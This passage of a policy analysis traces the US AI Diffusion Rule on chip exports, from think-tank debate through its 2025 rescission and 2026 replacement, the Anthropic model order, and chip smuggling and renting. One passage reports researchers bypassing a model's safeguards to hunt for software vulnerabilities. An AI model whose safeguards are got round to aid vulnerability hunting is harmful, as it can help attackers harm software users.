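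The rule's opponents disagreed about whether to restrict sales to China itself. Glueck wrote that US industry "does not oppose greater export controls in this space". TechNet suggested limiting China's output with sanctions like those the first Trump administration imposed on Huawei. But ITIF called even the original chip controls misguided. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published on 5 May, it accepted keeping chips from China's military but called the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It preferred to control the machines that make chips.

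ITIF's position is arguably more consistent, because if lost sales in Malaysia would help Huawei, lost sales in China should help it much more. Oracle and TechNet could answer that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did, as Harithas believed, while Malaysia might not. Thierer's position was between the two, since he doubted the controls but accepted some of them for the time being.

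The think tanks also disagreed about what to do with the rule. Villasenor wanted to shelve it, while Harithas wanted to keep it and add a "Tier 2A", with larger allocations and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. R Street's request to "revise and limit" the rule was closer to the trade associations' position than to Villasenor's, although Thierer cited Villasenor to support it.

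R Street shared the companies' general belief that the United States would do better by competing than by restricting its own exports, but it said little about their lost sales, compliance costs or lack of consultation. It also did not develop the argument that the rule would protect large companies from competition, which is surprising for a free-market institute. Villasenor, by contrast, called the rule "a centrally planned global computing economy" and predicted that the approved cloud companies would use their closeness to regulators to keep their privileges. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of a "global oligopoly" that would hurt smaller American cloud providers.

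R Street also did not discuss the control on model weights. Matt Mittelsteadt, whose earlier article Thierer had quoted, wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposed requiring licenses for weights. Glueck found it absurd that BIS would control a closed model but not the same model once its developer had published it. Castro thought the control would burden American developers of closed models while foreign competitors used open ones. The rule's exemption for weaker closed models partly met this objection. Harithas worried that the exemption for open-weight models would push countries towards using them, a field where China was strong. TechNet wanted to remove the distinction between open and closed models but did not say whether to exempt the closed ones or control the open ones. Thierer, who wanted American open-source AI to spread, would have strongly opposed controls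 on open models.

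## The rescission of May 2025 and what happened afterwards

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. The formal repeal came in November 2026.

### The official reasons

BIS had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In the May announcement, BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). The diplomatic complaint was about the tiers, since the rule had put dozens of friendly countries in the second one. On the day of the announcement, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI,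 told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology around the world.

These reasons overlap with R Street's only in general terms. Thierer had also warned about American innovation and leadership, but the complaints about complexity and second-tier treatment came from companies, and Microsoft's Brad Smith had made the second one at length. There is no sign that R Street influenced the decision. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The government also went further than R Street's Thierer, who wanted it to "revise and limit" the rule.

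BIS continued to control chips after it rescinded the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS issued the same day. One was a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, and another advised companies on how to spot diversion. The third applied an existing ban, General Prohibition 10, to advanced Chinese chips. The ban forbids people to use or service a product that they know was made or exported in violation of US controls. BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend chips violated these controls because Huawei depended on American technology to make them.

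*Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that BIS at first said using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Three days later, BIS issued a new press release with milder wording about the risks of using them. Under either version, a Malaysian company that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's might be breaking American law. The administration was therefore trying to prevent such replacements partly by making Huawei's chips risky to use.

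### Eighteen months without a repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release can't repeal a regulation. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows such filings, could not explain the withdrawal in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

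Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule. If so, Commerce should have sent it to Congress, which could have voted it down. Commerce replied that the release was only a first step and told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, accepted that argument for the planned repeal, which wasn't yet final. But it found that the order not to enforce was a rule, because it was final, applied to every exporter and suspended their licensing and reporting duties. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because it was still in force and the government has five years to bring a case.

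The press release may also have opened a loophole. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 May 2026, a year after the press release, BIS answered that it did.

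NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad that year, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips. Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They may be right legally, but exporters were evidently unsure.

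BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was also an interim final rule. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. In their place, BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five former Tier 2 countries that it thought likely to let chips through to China. It also began requiring licences for chips going to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

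The timing had a lot to do with politics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS did not even write the rule itself. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

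The November rule meets the companies' main objections. Poland, India and Israel can buy freely again. American companies can build in the five listed countries without this licence if the exporter reports the shipments, so a 7 percent limit no longer restricts Oracle's plans for Malaysia. But a local buyer in those countries could be worse off than under the old rule. A Malaysian university that wanted 500 H100s could have used the old rule's exception for small orders. That exception appears to have been rescinded with the rest of the rule, so the university would need a licence.

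BIS also returned to listing countries, a method the Carnegie Endowment had called "whack-a-mole". It can add more countries, but smugglers will probably move before it does.

### More exports, including to China

The week BIS dropped the rule, Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI deals there, including a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

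Each approval was more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a Tier 2 country for three years. But a company with the rule's trusted status could have held that many chips from the second quarter of 2026, so the rule might have delayed these shipments by a few months and added paperwork. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the full five-gigawatt campus would run about 3.6 million H100s, far more than the limit of about 320,000 that the rule would have set for a validated company in 2027.

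Both countries still needed licences under the 2023 controls. The government therefore went back to negotiating large deals one at a time, a practice Biden officials had hoped to replace with a published procedure.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an executive order creating an AI exports programme. The programme offers allies and partners ready-made packages of infrastructure, tools and models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). This was close to what Thierer had asked for in March, and R Street welcomed the plan. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to check where chips are, so R Street's support for it does not show that R Street wanted the controls removed.

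Policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued on 15 January 2026, ended the presumption of denial for chips of that class and let officials decide case by case, subject to conditions. The H200 has more memory than the H100, which BIS had proposed rationing in Chile a year earlier, and calculates as fast.

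The administration argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. This applied the substitution argument to China itself, as ITIF had wanted. Beijing responded by discouraging its companies from buying H20s, which supports Oracle and TechNet's view that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the administration used export controls in a way that the AI Diffusion Rule had not. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. He said it needed a licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

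According to Anthropic, the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved.

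The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted who could hold a model's weights, but Lutnick's order restricted who could use the model. The order also went against BIS's long-held position that running software on an American server for foreign customers who can't download it is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position through several advisory opinions.

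Thierer objected more strongly to this order than he ever had to the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days after Lutnick's letter, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, published *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* in Out of Control. They had previously opposed a White House adviser's idea of licensing advanced models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They thought the Anthropic order was worse, because a few officials had forced a company to withdraw a popular product without explaining why. They expected companies to hold back new models if this continued, and called on Congress to pass a law with "clear standards and transparent procedures".

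Thierer also saw favouritism in it. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, he worried about "politically unfavored actors" having to pull their models late on a Friday to satisfy people in the administration.

These are mainly objections to arbitrary power. They applied much less to the AI Diffusion Rule because companies could read its conditions in advance, as Janet Egan had pointed out. Thierer and Chilson did not make this comparison.

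In R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), Thierer's colleague Mark Dalton questioned whether such an order could work at all, arguing that export controls function only where there are "physical chokepoints". Inspectors can track a physical product by its serial number, check where it is stored and visit to see who is using it. But a customer of a cloud model needs only an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and can pass the model's answers to anyone. Dalton added that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

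Dalton's argument works well against the Anthropic order. But it tends to support the larger part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the controls on chips, because chips have serial numbers and sit in buildings. This fits Thierer's 2025 view that some hardware controls would still have a role. However, Dalton makes physical tracking sound more reliable than it is, since Gregory Allen had described copied serial numbers to Congress.

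Others thought the order would push foreign customers away from American AI. Dean Ball, who had served as an AI adviser in the administration, told Axios that it showed the exports programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the lesson for other countries was not to build their future on US AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, linked the order to a wider push for "AI sovereignty", in which governments want AI that no foreign power can switch off. The order seems to have given customers a stronger reason to look elsewhere than the AI Diffusion Rule did, because it cut off a service people were already using, whereas the rule would have limited future purchases. However, the order lasted only 18 days, and none of these writers showed that customers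 had left.

### Did buyers turn to China?

Opponents of the rule had predicted that Tier 2 buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers if the United States capped their purchases. BIS never enforced the caps, so later events can't show whether the prediction was right, but they can help show whether China had enough chips to supply those buyers.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. SemiAnalysis's forecast was far higher, at 1.8 million. Kessler ran the controls and had some reason to make them look effective, so the true figure may be higher than his. If he was right, matching a single country's allocation would have taken more than half of Huawei's output for the year with 910Bs, or about a third with the newer 910C, which is about twice as fast.

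Huawei seems to have sold very few chips abroad in that period. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascends by 2026, but withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascends there. If the chips had been 910Bs, the 3,000 together would have matched about 850 to 1,200 H100s, fewer than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one Malaysian buyer import in a year without a licence.

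The Biden officials' reply that China had little to sell held up in 2025, but it may not have held for all three years that the allocations covered. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Demand inside China was also growing, so higher output would not necessarily have meant more exports. BIS's warning about Ascend chips makes the 2025 evidence harder to interpret, because some foreign buyers may have stayed away for fear of American penalties.

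Chinese AI models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that Chinese open-weight models had about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Thierer had warned that China would "fill that gap" if the United States restricted open-source AI, but China gained this lead without any such restriction. The downloads are weak evidence of how far Chinese chips have spread, because people outside China can run these models on Nvidia hardware.

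### Did chips reach China through other countries?

The rule's defenders had predicted that chips would keep reaching China through countries with looser controls. There is more evidence for this, but it includes both illegal smuggling and renting chips, which was mostly legal.

Smuggling was already widespread before the rule, though its scale is very uncertain. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025 federal prosecutors announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s using false paperwork. A further licence requirement might not have stopped people who were already falsifying paperwork. The reported shipments of Blackwell chips to DeepSeek fit the prediction of the rule's defenders better,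 since smugglers had supposedly first installed the chips in countries that permitted their sale.

Renting was simpler because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Jakarta that it could not import to Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use them. US officials have also alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, used Nvidia servers in Thailand, which may also have been legal if Moonshot only rented them.

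The AI Diffusion Rule might not have prevented the Indonesian deal. The chips came to roughly 83 million TPP, which was too much for the small-order exception but only about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation. The seller would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval. Officials would at least have seen the application and could have asked who the customer was.

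The November 2026 rule deals with this more directly. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The Indonesian chips would have been nearly seven times that limit. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. This could cover much of what ByteDance does with its data centres in Malaysia, although an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is recommending videos or training a language model.

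John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". That is evidence that the Biden officials had identified a real problem, but not that the AI Diffusion Rule would have solved it. The direct controls on China also stayed in place, though they loosened in 2026, so Chinese companies had a reason to smuggle or rent chips with or without the AI Diffusion Rule. For a year, some of them may also have been able to buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries without a licence, because of confusion over how the government had dropped that rule.
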